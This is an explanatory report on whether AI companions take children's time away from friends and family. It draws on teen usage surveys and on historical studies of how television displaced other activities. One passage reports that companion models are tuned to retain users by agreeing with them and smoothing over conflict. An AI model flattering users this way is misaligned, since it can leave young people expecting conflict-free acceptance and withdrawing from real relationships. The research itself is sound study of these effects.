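# Do AI companions displace children's time with friends and family?

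## What does it mean for an AI companion to displace people?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, emotional support, role-play or company. Nearly three in four American teenagers had tried one by mid-2025, according to *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), a survey release from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for young people. Critics fear that these teenagers are giving software time and trust that would otherwise have gone to friends and family. Researchers call this displacement. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s while studying children and television, and others later applied it to the internet and social media.

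### Apps, chatbots and talking toys

The clearest examples of AI companions are apps made to provide company, such as Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and CHAI. Teenagers can use them to role-play, talk over a bad day or just chat. Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat* (2025) reports that Common Sense Media described such companions as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" and distinguished them from AI assistants and homework tools.

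In practice, companion and general-purpose chatbots overlap. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT is mainly for answering questions and doing tasks, but a fourteen-year-old can also tell it about a quarrel with her best friend. *I am here for you* (2025), a study of how conversational styles appeal to adolescents, notes that a growing share of chatbots, including general-purpose ones, speak in a way that feels like a relationship. Companies also market toys with similar technology directly to younger children, according to CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* (2026). One example is a $120 stuffed panda, which was among seven chatbot toys that a consumer group tested for the 2026 holiday season, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

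States define AI companions differently. New York's statute, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), requires a companion to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by doing all three of the following: remembering past sessions, asking unprompted emotional questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency. California's definition, in the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations, so a general chatbot could qualify. For the question of what children lose, how they use a chatbot matters more than how it was designed, so companion use includes an evening spent confiding in a homework chatbot but not one spent learning fractions from Replika.

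Unlike television, all of these respond to the child. *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction* (2026), an article on early childhood, points to open-ended dialogue, replies that fit the context and an impression of continuity from one session to the next. Companions are also available at any hour and need no second person. That last feature distinguishes them from instant messaging, an earlier source of worry. In *Online Communication and Adolescent Well-Being*, Valkenburg and Peter (2007) surveyed 1,210 Dutch 10- to 17-year-olds, and 91% said they often or always used instant messaging to talk with existing friends. Because time spent messaging was largely time with friends, reassuring results about it do not automatically apply to companions.

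### What the child would otherwise have done

The term "displacement effects" comes from *Television and the Child* (Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince, 1958), a large English study of 10- to 14-year-olds. It refers to the effects of the time spent viewing, as opposed to the effects of what is on the screen. Time with an AI companion necessarily takes time from something else, so the dispute is over what it replaces. *Social media use, social displacement, and well-being* (Hall and Liu, 2022) describes the worrying version, in which time on the medium replaces face-to-face time, particularly with close friends and family.

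An AI companion displaces people when using it causes a child to interact with them less than she otherwise would have. The right comparison is therefore between a girl who uses a companion and the same girl, in the same weeks, without it, which nobody can observe. Comparing her at thirteen with herself at eleven is not enough, because most children drift away from their parents over those two years anyway. A classmate who has no companion is also an inadequate comparison, since the two girls may have differed from the start.

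An invented case shows what the claim amounts to. Suppose a twelve-year-old talks to a companion for 40 minutes a day, and suppose that without it she would have spent 20 of those minutes watching videos, 10 on homework and sleep, and 10 talking with friends and family. Dividing the human minutes lost by the minutes of use gives her displacement ratio:

10 ÷ 40 = 0.25

Of the 40 minutes she spends with the companion each day, 10 would otherwise have been spent with people, so she loses 70 minutes a week with them. A critic who counts all 40 minutes as time taken from her friends overstates the loss fourfold. A company that replies that she would only have been watching videos is right about just 20 of those minutes. Losing homework time and sleep may also harm her, but it doesn't reduce her time with people.

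The ratio can be negative or greater than one. If the companion encourages her to ring a friend and she talks to people for five minutes more each day than she otherwise would, the ratio is −5 ÷ 40, or −0.125. If she turns down a three-hour visit to spend 40 minutes with the companion, the ratio for that afternoon is 4.5. The ratio is also the same whether the lost minutes would have been a bedtime talk with her father or an argument about the remote control. And losing ten minutes is a much bigger loss to a child who has half an hour of company a day than to one who has five hours.

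### Time, roles and skills

Functional displacement occurs when a companion takes over a role, such as confidant or adviser, whether or not the child's total time with people changes. For example, a boy can spend as much time with his parents as before but stop telling them anything. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of parenting and teenager forums on Reddit, found that parents and teenagers brought up social displacement at about the same rate, roughly 9%. Parents mostly meant lost conversation between parent and child, not lost contact with peers. One parent asked why a child would bring anything to a parent who might refuse when a companion never will. Forum posts show what people worry about and cannot establish how often it happens, but these posts describe a loss that measuring time together would not detect.

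An AI companion can also reduce a child's time with people without taking over anyone's role in the child's life. A girl who plays a fantasy adventure with a chatbot instead of hanging about with the children next door loses their company, but she may still take every worry to her sister.

A further claim is that children lose social skills, such as cooperating, reading other people's feelings and settling conflicts. *Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* (2026), a theoretical article on adolescents, argues that young people learn to take another's perspective by living through disagreement, disappointment and making up. Companion models are tuned to keep users, so they agree with them and smooth over conflict. The article argues that a teenager who spends long enough with such a companion, and relies on little else, may come to expect acceptance without conflict, find real friends disappointing,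 and withdraw from them.

That argument treats two mechanisms as one. The first is lost practice, which requires the companion to replace time with people. The second is a changed expectation, which can develop without any such replacement. A boy who spends as much time with friends as before, and confides in the same people, could still pick up the habit of walking off when somebody contradicts him. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of emerging adults with AI partners, distinguishes the two. It suggests that constant accommodation can make the give and take of human relationships feel less worthwhile and, separately, that companions compete for attention. One participant said that talking to her AI partner had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. These are adults' accounts of themselves. For children, the practice argument must also account for school, where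 most of them deal with other children for hours a day, so losing ten minutes with people might not affect a sociable child's skills.

### Rival hypotheses

Valkenburg and Peter laid out the main disagreement about online communication using a chain of effects, in which use of the medium changes time with existing friends, which changes the quality of those friendships, which changes well-being. The disagreement is about the first link. The displacement hypothesis holds that using the medium reduces time with friends, while the stimulation hypothesis holds that it increases or improves contact with people. Messaging can stimulate contact because friends use it to arrange to meet. A companion would need a different mechanism, and *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) takes one from attachment theory: the companion might serve as a "secure base", a source of comfort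 from which a person ventures out towards others. Some teenagers do use companions to practise social interaction, but it still needs to be shown that they then try what they practised with classmates.

In compensation, the cause runs the other way, and children turn to the medium because they already lack company. (Some authors also use the word for the separate hope that lonely people gain support this way.) Himmelweit and her colleagues found that children who watched a lot of television, particularly the intelligent ones, did so because they had trouble making friends or problems at home. They added that easy access to television then made those problems worse, which they called a vicious circle. So compensation and displacement can both happen to the same child, one after the other.

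According to the principle of functional equivalence, a new medium replaces activities that met the same need less well. In the English study, younger children went to the cinema less once they had television, because the two were more or less interchangeable for them. Adolescents cut their visits only slightly, and only for a while, because the cinema was where they met friends away from home. The study also proposed that new media displace loosely structured activities before organised ones. If both principles apply to AI companions, a companion would take very little time from football practice and rather more from idle talk and late-night calls for advice. The size of the displacement ratio would then depend on what the child uses the companion for.

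*Assessing the displacement effects of the Internet* (Lee and Leung, 2006) describes a rival to the displacement view, in which people with a strong need satisfy it from every available source, so heavy users of a new medium also use the old ones more. By that reasoning, a talkative teenager would talk more to both the chatbot and her friends.

These ideas grew up around older media, and what follows for companions is extrapolation. For a lonely child and a sociable one they come out roughly like this:

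| Hypothesis | A lonely child | A sociable child |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Has few minutes of company to lose, but may stop looking for more | Loses more minutes, out of a fuller social day |
| Stimulation | Rehearses with the companion, then approaches classmates | Gets new things to talk about and advice on friendships; contact holds or grows |
| Compensation | Uses the companion heavily because company is scarce; use does not lower contact | Has little reason to use it much |
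| Functional equivalence | Gives up whatever filled the gap before, such as video | Keeps friends for shared activities, but may take some confidences to the companion |

A survey finding that heavy users are lonely is therefore very weak evidence for displacement over compensation, since we would expect that result from either. Studying sociable children would be a better test. If their time with friends fell after they got a companion, and would not have fallen otherwise, compensation could not explain the drop.

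### Three ways to look for an effect

Sun (2026), in *Online–Offline Social Interaction, Interpersonal Well-Being, and Age Cohort Resilience Among Chinese Adolescents*, used 2018 survey data on 1,486 children aged 10 to 15 and found that those who communicated more online also went out more with friends. This correlation could arise because messaging leads to outings, because outings lead to messaging, or because outgoing children do more of both.

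Asking people whether AI has replaced their time with others does not establish that it has. Xiao (2026), in *Companion-oriented AI chatbot use and loneliness among Chinese emerging adults*, surveyed 843 AI companion users aged 18 to 29. Companion use correlated at 0.44 with the belief that AI chat had replaced time with people, but at only −0.11 with how often respondents reported seeing friends or family (0 means no relation, and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The frequency question was coarse, which would weaken its correlation, and the belief questions mentioned chatting with AI, which would strengthen theirs. Even so, the gap is a good reason to treat "AI took time from my friends" as an opinion about a cause, as Xiao does.

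In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Random assignment spreads lonely and outgoing people across both groups, so it is the likely cause of any later difference too large to be chance. Those who abstained for longer met more people in person and spent more time socialising. In written answers, they described asking other people for help with tasks they would have given to AI, which suggests functional displacement. But 84.4% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use, so the trial is only indirect evidence about children who talk to chatbots for company. Participants also knew that they had given up AI, which may have affected what they did and reported.

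Researchers cannot always assign who gets a technology, but sometimes an outside event partly determines this, creating a natural experiment. While Himmelweit's team was at work, a new transmitter opened near Norwich, where few people had been able to receive television. The team tested nearly all the city's children in two age groups, waited almost a year for families to buy sets, and then compared children whose families had bought one with children whose families had not. The transmitter's arrival had nothing to do with any child's friendships, but families still chose whether to buy a set, and the Norwich results suggested that the parents who bought early were already more relaxed about bedtimes. Anyone who had looked only at the children with televisions a year later could easily have concluded that television caused their late nights.

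## How much do children use AI companions, and for what?

About a third of the young people in recent surveys use AI for company or other social purposes, and roughly one in eight American teenagers uses an AI companion every day. Published figures for American teenagers alone range from 9% to 72%, mainly because the surveys count different things. All of these figures are self-reported.

### What the surveys counted

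*Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025) reports the highest figure: 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used an AI companion at least once, which Common Sense Media announced as "nearly 3 in 4". It also reports that 52% used one at least a few times a month and 13% used one daily. The research organisation NORC surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,060 teenagers in April and May 2025. Respondents read that AI companions are digital friends "designed to have conversations that feel personal and meaningful", and that ChatGPT or Claude counted when someone used them as companions.

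Many of the 72% were probably thinking of ordinary chatbot use. When the survey asked how teenagers used or viewed companions, 46% of the whole sample chose "tool or program" and only 33% chose any social use. A year later, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) found that 71% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 77% of 16- and 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot for any purpose. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough. But if 72% really had used a companion in 2025, almost every teenager who had used a chatbot must have used one as a companion.

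The 33% is a better measure of companionship, though it is still broad. Teenagers could choose more than one use: 18% used companions to practise conversation or social skills, 12% for emotional support, 12% for role-play, 9% as a friend or best friend, and 8% for romance or flirting. Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025, according to slides for Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, so some of this use may since have moved to other products.

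The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, surveyed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between 28 May and 21 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*). *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 82% had used AI to look things up, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Many of the respondents were adults.

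The youth charity OnSide and the polling company YouGov surveyed 5,035 people aged 11 to 18 in England. YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation 2025* reports that 39% had turned to chatbots for "advice, company or support". If English teenagers are similar to Gallup's respondents, advice accounts for much of that 39%.

An earlier Digital Wellness Lab survey, reported in *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), included only teenagers who had already used a chatbot. It covered nearly 3,000 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States, Brazil and France, recruited through an online panel in late 2025. It defined chatbots as apps or platforms that "use natural human language" to answer questions, create things, help with tasks or have a conversation, which covers almost everything on the market. About 30% of the Americans, 34% of the Brazilians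 and 14% of the French often or almost always used one to socialise for companionship. If about 73% of American teenagers have used a chatbot, as the Common Sense Media census suggests, then about 22% of all American teenagers use one this way often or almost always.

Most of the spread disappears once the figures are in order from the broadest question to the narrowest:

| What counted as use | Who answered | Share | Source |
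|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI, including search summaries | US, 9–17 | 86% | Common Sense Media |
| A companion, at least once | US, 13–17 | 72% | Robb and Mann |
| A companion, at least a few times a month | US, 13–17 | 52% | Robb and Mann |
| A chatbot for advice, company or support | England, 11–18 | 39% | YouthLink Scotland |
| AI as a companion | 16 countries, 15–22 | 33% | Gault |
| A companion for any social purpose | US, 13–17 | 33% | Robb and Mann |
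| A chatbot for company, often or almost always | US chatbot users, 13–17 | about 30% | Bickham and colleagues |
| A companion, daily | US, 13–17 | 13% | Robb and Mann |
| A companion as a friend or best friend | US, 13–17 | 9% | Robb and Mann |

### Children under 13

Much less is known about younger children. The Common Sense Media census includes the youngest children of any of these surveys. It covered 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 58% of 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, although Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI requires users to be at least 13. Another 2026 figure is that 17% of 9- to 12-year-olds use AI daily, but that question counted the summaries at the top of search results as AI, so a child who only reads those every day would be included.

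Among the 9- to 12-year-olds who used AI, 91% had used it for fun and 42% for information or advice about their health or body. Among 16- and 17-year-old users, 75% had used it for health or body questions. The census's key findings break down more companion-like uses only for the whole age range, in which 37% of AI users had discussed feelings or personal problems with it and 40% had practised conversations or social skills. If discussing personal problems with AI becomes more common with age, as asking about health does, fewer than 37% of the youngest users do it. None of these surveys covers children under nine, although talking toys are also sold for that age group.

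### Reasons for use

Robb and Mann asked the 758 companion users in their sample why they used one, and let them choose up to three reasons. The most common were entertainment (30%) and curiosity about the technology (28%). Eighteen percent wanted advice, 17% valued having someone to talk to at any time, 14% liked that companions don't judge them, and 12% said they could tell a companion things they wouldn't tell friends or family. Only 9% chose "It's easier than talking to real people", and 6% said it helped them feel less lonely.

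Bickham and colleagues found that far more users consider chatbots easier to talk to. In their American sample, 65% of daily chatbot users and 36% of less frequent users agreed that interacting with their chatbot was easier or more comfortable than dealing with a real person. Together, that is nearly half of recent users, about five times Robb and Mann's 9%. The online panel may have attracted keener users, but the format of the question probably matters more. Respondents can agree with a statement without weighing it against other reasons, whereas choosing ease from a list means putting it ahead of fun and curiosity. A boy can find a chatbot easier to talk to than his classmates and still open it mainly because he is bored. Robb and Mann's figure is therefore the better estimate of how many use companions because people are hard to talk to.

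Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries. More than a third had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). Nearly everyone has a relative they would rather not confide in, so this finding doesn't show that young people find AI companions easier to confide in than people in general.

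In Robb and Mann's survey, 39% of companion users said they had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life, most commonly starting conversations (18%). This gives the stimulation hypothesis a little support. But just 7% of users gave practice as a reason for using a companion, and a teenager who remembers starting a conversation can't know whether she would have done it without the practice.

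Most teenagers in Bickham and colleagues' survey who had sought personal advice from a chatbot had also gone to a parent or guardian about the same topic. The share was more than 70% in the United States and Brazil, and 55% in France. These teenagers may still have told the parent or guardian later, or told them less, than they would have without a chatbot.

### Friends and loneliness

In the Gallup survey, 93% of respondents had a close friend whom they saw in person. Only 41% rated their in-person friendship high in support and closeness, according to Век's *Исследование* (2026), although Gault describes these friendships as strong. In addition, 37% had a close friend they knew only online. Just 4% had close digital relationships and no friend they met in person.

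By these figures, most companion users had a close in-person friend. Even if all of the 7% of respondents without one used AI as a companion, they would make up only 7 of every 33 companion users, or 21%. At least 79% of companion users therefore had a close friendship that companion use could displace.

People with close friends can still be lonely, and Gallup found more loneliness among those who used AI for company. Gallup said it could not tell whether loneliness had led young people to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both.

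The Common Sense Media census shows a similar pattern among children aged 9 to 17. The share who felt lonely at least some of the time was 54% among daily AI users, 47% among weekly users, 44% among monthly users and 33% among those who used AI less often or never. This is weak evidence about companions, because daily users might only be using AI for homework. Teenagers are also more likely than younger children to use AI daily, so if they are also lonelier, age would explain some of the pattern. Discussing feelings or personal problems with AI is closer to companion use. Among AI users in the census, 48% of those who had a harder time making friends had done this, compared with 31% of those who found it not hard at all. Children who struggle to make friends could be turning to AI to compensate, but children who practise less with people could also come to find friendship harder.

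### Minutes of use and the time they can replace

These surveys all measure how often young people use AI, but none measures how many minutes they spend on it. Researchers could get that from company logs, but the closest log data cover adults and count messages. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection, compared with 28.8% for practical guidance. Many people could still be confiding in ChatGPT occasionally, and the analysis doesn't cover companion apps.

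The time a child spends with an AI companion limits how much time with friends and family it can directly replace. If she only swaps one activity for the other, ten minutes with a companion can replace at most ten minutes with people. She loses more than that only if she also changes what she does at other times, for example by turning down a visit.

We can roughly calculate this cap for American teenagers from Robb and Mann's frequencies if we assume that every session lasts half an hour and that "a few times" and "several times" both mean three. Both numbers are invented. We also count the least frequent users' time as zero, which slightly understates the total.

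| How often they use a companion | Share of teenagers | Most time a swap could take, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or less than a few times a month | 48% | about 0 |
| More often, but less than a few times a week | 18% | 3 |
| A few times a week | 21% | 13 |
| Once a day | 5% | 30 |
| Several times a day | 8% | 90 |

Averaged over all teenagers, the cap is about 12 minutes a day. With a displacement ratio of 0.25, as in the invented case of the twelve-year-old, the average loss would be 3 minutes a day. The Survey Center on American Life (2026) puts American teenagers' average time on social media at 2.8 hours a day or more, so there is plenty of other screen time for companions to replace.

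If sessions are the same length for everyone, the 8% who use companions several times a day account for 60% of all the minutes in this calculation. If heavy users also have longer sessions, their share is greater. A study that averages over all teenagers could therefore find almost no lost time even if a small group were losing an hour a day.

Frequent users also seem more attached to their chatbots. In Bickham and colleagues' American sample, 49% of daily users said they had developed a close relationship with their chatbot, compared with 17% of less frequent users. Daily users were also more likely to say it helped them feel less lonely (57% compared with 27%). Daily use may have produced the attachment, or teenagers who were already attached may have been more likely to use their chatbot every day.

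In Robb and Mann's survey, 80% of companion users said they spent more time with friends, online or in person, than with companions, while 13% divided their time about equally and 6% spent more with companions. Robb and Mann take this as a sign that most teenagers put human connection first. But it doesn't rule out displacement, because a boy who has cut his time with friends from four hours to two, and now spends an hour with a companion, would still be in the 80%. The question also leaves out time with family.

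The cap on minutes doesn't limit functional displacement, because a girl needs only five minutes to tell a chatbot, instead of her mother, about a bully. Among the companion users Robb and Mann surveyed, 33% had at some point talked to a companion instead of a real person about something important or serious: 17% had done so once or twice, 12% occasionally and 4% frequently. That means about 24% of all American teenagers had ever done so, and about 3% did so frequently. These figures rely on the teenagers' own judgment of what the companion replaced, and some of them might otherwise have told nobody.

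## What did television take time from?

Television took most of its time from radio, the cinema and comics. Young children also played less and went to bed a little later, and adults in Canada and Indonesia took less part in community groups. Children may also have lost time with their parents, but the evidence for that is only correlational.

Researchers could best study displacement while television was new. Broadcasts reached some towns years before others, usually because of a transmitter's range or a mountain in the way, which had little to do with how sociable the local children were. Researchers could therefore use a town without television to estimate what a similar town would have been like if television had never come. AI companions don't allow this comparison because anyone with a phone can download one.

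### Matched classmates in England

Himmelweit and colleagues carried out their main survey in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol in 1955. They tested 4,500 children and paired each viewer with a child of the same sex, age, intelligence and social class who had no television at home, from the same classroom where possible. This matching left 1,854 children. Before the researchers had mentioned television to them, the children kept a diary for a week of everything they did between leaving school and going to bed.

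The viewers watched for 11 to 13 hours a week. Television took the most time from radio, which children almost completely stopped listening to once they had a television. Viewers spent about as long on homework as their matched classmates and took part in as many school activities outside lessons. Outdoor play and, for adolescents, social life competed most strongly with television, and the average child put both ahead of viewing.

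Viewers went to Sunday school less regularly than children without television, but television does not seem to have been the cause. The team's Norwich study showed that children whose families later bought a set were already going less often before it arrived. Families who bought early tended to be less religious. With the main survey alone, the difference would have looked like time with people lost to television. The Norwich comparison included only 370 children, though, so it could have missed modest effects.

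Pairing viewers with non-viewers from the same classroom can also understate how much play television displaced. If half the boys in a class stay in to watch television after tea, the other half have fewer boys to play football with and may play less too. A comparison of the two groups would then miss the decline among non-viewers. Comparing whole towns avoids this problem.

### Teletown and Radiotown

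For *Television in the Lives of Our Children*, Schramm, Lyle and Parker (1961) looked for an American town without television and failed to find one. Even in isolated places where fewer than 20% of homes had paid for a cable connection, more than three-quarters of the children watched regularly. They watched at friends' houses, or got a blurred picture by pointing their aerials at nearby mountains.

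In 1959 the team found what they wanted in western Canada. "Teletown" and "Radiotown" each had about 5,000 people, with similar industry, local government and schools. More than 75% of Teletown's children had a television at home, while Radiotown was 200 miles from the nearest ordinary station. The researchers studied children in the first, sixth and tenth grades. For the first-graders, who were five or six, the differences between the towns nearly add up:

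| Activity | Radiotown | Teletown | Difference, minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching television | almost none | 1 hour 40 minutes | +100 |
| Listening to radio | 56 minutes | 21 minutes | −35 |
| Playing | 3 hours 25 minutes | 2 hours 52 minutes | −33 |
| Films and comics | more | less | about −20 |
| Time before bed | earlier bedtime | 13 minutes later | 13 gained from sleep |

About 55 of the 100 minutes came from other media and 33 from play. If all the lost play had been with other children, the displacement ratio for playmates would have been about 0.33. Some of it must have been solitary, so the true ratio was lower, although Schramm and colleagues thought that play with other children had suffered particularly. The ratio also doesn't count time spent watching television with others, so a child who lost half an hour with a playmate may have spent it watching with a sibling.

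Older children seem to have lost much less time with people. Teletown's sixth-graders watched television for nearly three hours a day, but listened to the radio for only 57 minutes, compared with about three hours in Radiotown. They also read fewer comics and went to the cinema about once a month instead of four or five times. They spent only about 15 minutes less on homework and read books about as much as children in Radiotown. Apart from changes in media use, the researchers found little sign that older children lost time for anything except aimless, unorganised play.

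This fits functional equivalence, since radio, films and comics offered much the same entertainment as television. But children also went to the cinema less partly because Teletown's two cinemas had closed, which residents blamed on competition from television. Even children there who never watched television had therefore lost the local cinemas as a place to meet friends.

How long families had owned a television also matters. In the winter of 1950–51, when television was very new in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the psychologist Eleanor Maccoby interviewed 332 mothers there. Schramm and colleagues report her finding that children with a set at home had about an hour and a half less active play a day than children without one, nearly three times the gap between the Canadian first-graders. The comparison is rough because the children's ages differed, but novelty probably explains part of the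 difference, since children typically watched about an hour a day more in the first months after their family bought a set than they did later. The early buyers in Cambridge may also have been unusual families, as they were in Norwich.

### Three towns in Australia and three in Canada

In the 1970s John Murray and Susan Kippax compared three Australian towns: one with no television, one that had recently got it and one that had had it for years. *Only So Many Hours in a Day* (Hurwitz, Bickham and colleagues, 2020), a study of young children's time use, cites two findings from Murray and Kippax's 1978 work that seem to conflict. Children with access to television spent less time outside than children without it, but children who watched more television also played more.

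Television's arrival may draw a whole town's children indoors, even if the children there with the most free time both watch and play the most. A researcher who compared only children within the town might conclude that television displaces nothing. This is a serious problem for surveys of AI companions, which nearly always compare heavier users with lighter ones and have no town without AI companions for comparison.

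Tannis MacBeth Williams edited *The Impact of Television* (1986), a study of three isolated Canadian communities. Her team called them Notel (no television reception), Unitel (one channel), and Multitel (several channels). The researchers visited just before Notel got television and again two years later, so they could see whether Notel had been different from the start, as the Norwich buyers were, and whether its residents changed more than people in the other towns over the same period. Before television, people in Notel took part in community activities more than people in the other towns, especially in sport. Their participation fell after television arrived.

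This was the first strong evidence that television reduced the time people spent with each other as well as the time they spent listening to the radio. But only one town gained television, and something else that happened there in those two years could have caused the same changes. For example, if the man who ran Notel's hockey team had moved away, sport there could have declined even without television. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) points out that the political scientist Robert Putnam relied on this single study for causal evidence when he argued in *Bowling Alone* (2000) that television had done much to weaken American community life.

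### When viewing falls again

South Africa had no television service until 1976, so Mutz, Roberts and van Vuuren (1993) could use panel data from the same schoolchildren, surveyed repeatedly over eight years around its introduction. They could therefore examine what happened when a child began to watch more, and what happened if that child later watched less.

Researchers found that when children watched more television, it displaced some of their other activities, but when they watched less, they did not resume those activities.

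A boy might start watching 90 minutes of television a day and give up a daily half-hour of football with a neighbour. Three years later he is bored with most programmes and watches only 30 minutes. If displacement were fully reversible, cutting his viewing by two-thirds would give him back 20 of his 30 minutes of football. But by then the neighbour plays with somebody else, and the boy spends the spare hour listening to records. This is one plausible reason why activities fail to return, though the study did not establish it. The closed cinemas of Teletown suggest another.

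An experiment that takes a medium away can fail to detect displacement, because the lost time may not return when the medium goes. If teenagers gave up AI companions for two weeks and saw no more of their friends than before, the companions could still have taken time from those friendships, since the friends might have made other plans. Some losses do seem to be reversible, at least in adults. The ChatGPT users in Zhao and colleagues' trial socialised more when they gave up AI assistants.

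Hurwitz and colleagues explain that Mutz and her co-authors objected to most displacement research because it mixes differences between children with changes in the same child, although the hypothesis is about the changes. Even researchers who follow the same children can get the wrong estimate if they assume that an hour more of television and an hour less have equal and opposite effects. If an activity loses time when viewing rises but doesn't regain it when viewing falls, their estimate will fall between the actual loss and zero.

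### Mountains and village groups in Indonesia

The most convincing evidence that television reduces contact with people comes from adults. Olken surveyed more than 600 villages in East and Central Java in 2003 and 2004. Television stations placed their transmitters to reach the big cities, and mountains blocked the signal to some villages but not to others nearby. Olken compared villages within the same district and allowed for their elevation and distance from towns, so the remaining differences in reception depended largely on whether a mountain happened to be in the way.

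He then checked whether villages with good reception differed in other ways, using 24 characteristics that included population, schools, mosques and the presence of sports or youth groups in 1990, before private television. After he left out two subdistricts with extreme reception, none of the 24 was reliably related to the number of channels.

Each extra channel a village could receive was associated with 14 more minutes of television and radio a day for each adult, split evenly between the two. Terrain that lets through a television signal also lets through radio, so Olken could not separate their effects. Each extra channel was also associated with 6.8% fewer social groups, including neighbourhood associations, savings clubs and religious study circles. The average village had 179 groups, so this amounts to about 12 fewer.

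Adults also went to 11% fewer group meetings for each extra channel, according to local leaders. When Olken asked adults about their own attendance, the estimated fall was only about 4%, or one meeting in three months, and was not statistically significant.

A rough displacement ratio follows from these figures. Fourteen minutes a day comes to about 21 hours over three months. If a meeting lasts two hours (an invented figure), adults lost about two hours of meetings for those 21 hours of television and radio:

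2 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.1

So even where television reception clearly reduced village social life, perhaps a tenth of the extra media time came from organised groups. The share taken from all social contact could be higher, because this estimate omits informal visits. Visits to and from friends and neighbours also seemed to fall, though not reliably in every analysis. There was no sign that people had replaced meetings with evenings watching television at a neighbour's house. The fall in visits was largest for households without a television, possibly because their neighbours now preferred to stay in and watch. If so, television reduced social contact even for some people who didn't watch it.

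Olken's second method used the gradual spread of private television. Before 1993, Indonesians outside the capital could generally watch only the government's channel. By 2003 there were many more channels, but some areas could not receive them all. Olken compared the same areas before and after, and found that each additional channel lowered the chance that an adult had taken part in any social group in the past three months by 2.4 percentage points. When he used a physical model of how signals travel to isolate the effect of mountains, the estimate rose to 8 points. Using the same model, he found no reliable effect on how many types of organisation a village had.

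Both methods suggest that television and radio reduced participation, but they differ on religious groups. Attendance at these groups did not fall in the Java survey, while in the national data they accounted for part of the decline. When Olken repeated the Java analysis with a cruder official count of channels, he found no reliable effect on viewing time or the number of groups. He suggests that the official count, which recorded whether a channel could be received at all, doesn't capture whether the picture is good enough to watch.

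Olken measured only adults' participation. Savings clubs and road-building meetings are also easier to skip than school, where most children see their friends. His results show that a medium people use at home can reduce the time they spend with others, but he did not estimate the effect for children.

### Children's time with their parents

For children, researchers have mostly relied on time-use diaries. One large American study covered children aged 12 and under, whose caregivers usually recorded everything the child did on one weekday and one weekend day. University of Texas at Austin's *Study supports limiting television time for children* (2006), a press release about this work by Elizabeth Vandewater and her colleagues, reports that children who watched more television spent less time interacting with their parents and siblings. They also did less creative play, such as arts and crafts,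 and the older ones did less homework. Viewing had no relation to reading or to active outdoor play. (The release puts the sample at 2,900 children, while the journal article's abstract gives 1,712.)

The link between television and family time was strongest at ages 9 to 12. Vandewater attributed this to these children spending less time with their parents to begin with. If that is right, an hour of television matters more in a family that has only a couple of hours together in the evening.

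The diaries cannot show that television caused the loss of family time. Viewing was associated with less family time but not with less reading. This pattern is informative, but it could also arise because children watch television when family members are unavailable. For example, if a boy watches television until his mother gets home from working late, watching less would not give him more time with her.

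Researchers also don't always agree about what such diaries show. Hurwitz and colleagues note that Sandra Hofferth used a different portion of the same diary data and found that more television was associated with slightly less reading, as well as with less play and sleep.

Hurwitz and colleagues collected newer diaries in 2016, with funding from the toy company Hasbro. Parents of 70 children in Boston and 128 in Mexico City, mostly aged between two and a half and eight, recorded the child's day in 15-minute blocks. "Media" now covered computers, games and phones as well as television. At weekends, children who spent more time on screens played less in Boston but played more indoors in Mexico City. In both cities, children with more weekend screen time played less outside.

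Some families completed diaries for two weekend days, so the researchers could compare the same child on both days. The two cities still differed. On the day they used more media, Boston children played for 64 minutes less, although that comparison included only about 20 children. Mexico City children played indoors for 77 minutes more. For outdoor play, this stricter comparison gave no reliable result in either city.

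Screens are unlikely to have increased play in Mexico City and reduced it in Boston by the same mechanism. More likely, a day at home leaves time for both screens and play, and families in Mexico City spend more of their free days indoors because of pollution and crime. Parents could also tick several activities for the same quarter of an hour, and some may have counted a game on a tablet as play. The study is also limited as evidence about lost company because it reported what children were doing but not whom they were with. An hour spent building a tower counted as play whether a child was with her father or alone.

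Set out by activity, the findings on television and other screens show how much better the evidence is for lost radio than for lost company:

| Activity | Where it was lower | Where there was no reliable difference, or a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Radio, cinema, comics | English 10- to 14-year-olds (Himmelweit and colleagues); Canadian schoolchildren (Schramm and colleagues) | |
| Books | Many English children, though television also led some to books | Canadian sixth- and tenth-graders; American children in Vandewater's diaries |
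| Play | Canadian first-graders; creative play in Vandewater's diaries; Boston weekends (Hurwitz and colleagues) | Active play in Vandewater's diaries; indoor play rose in Mexico City |
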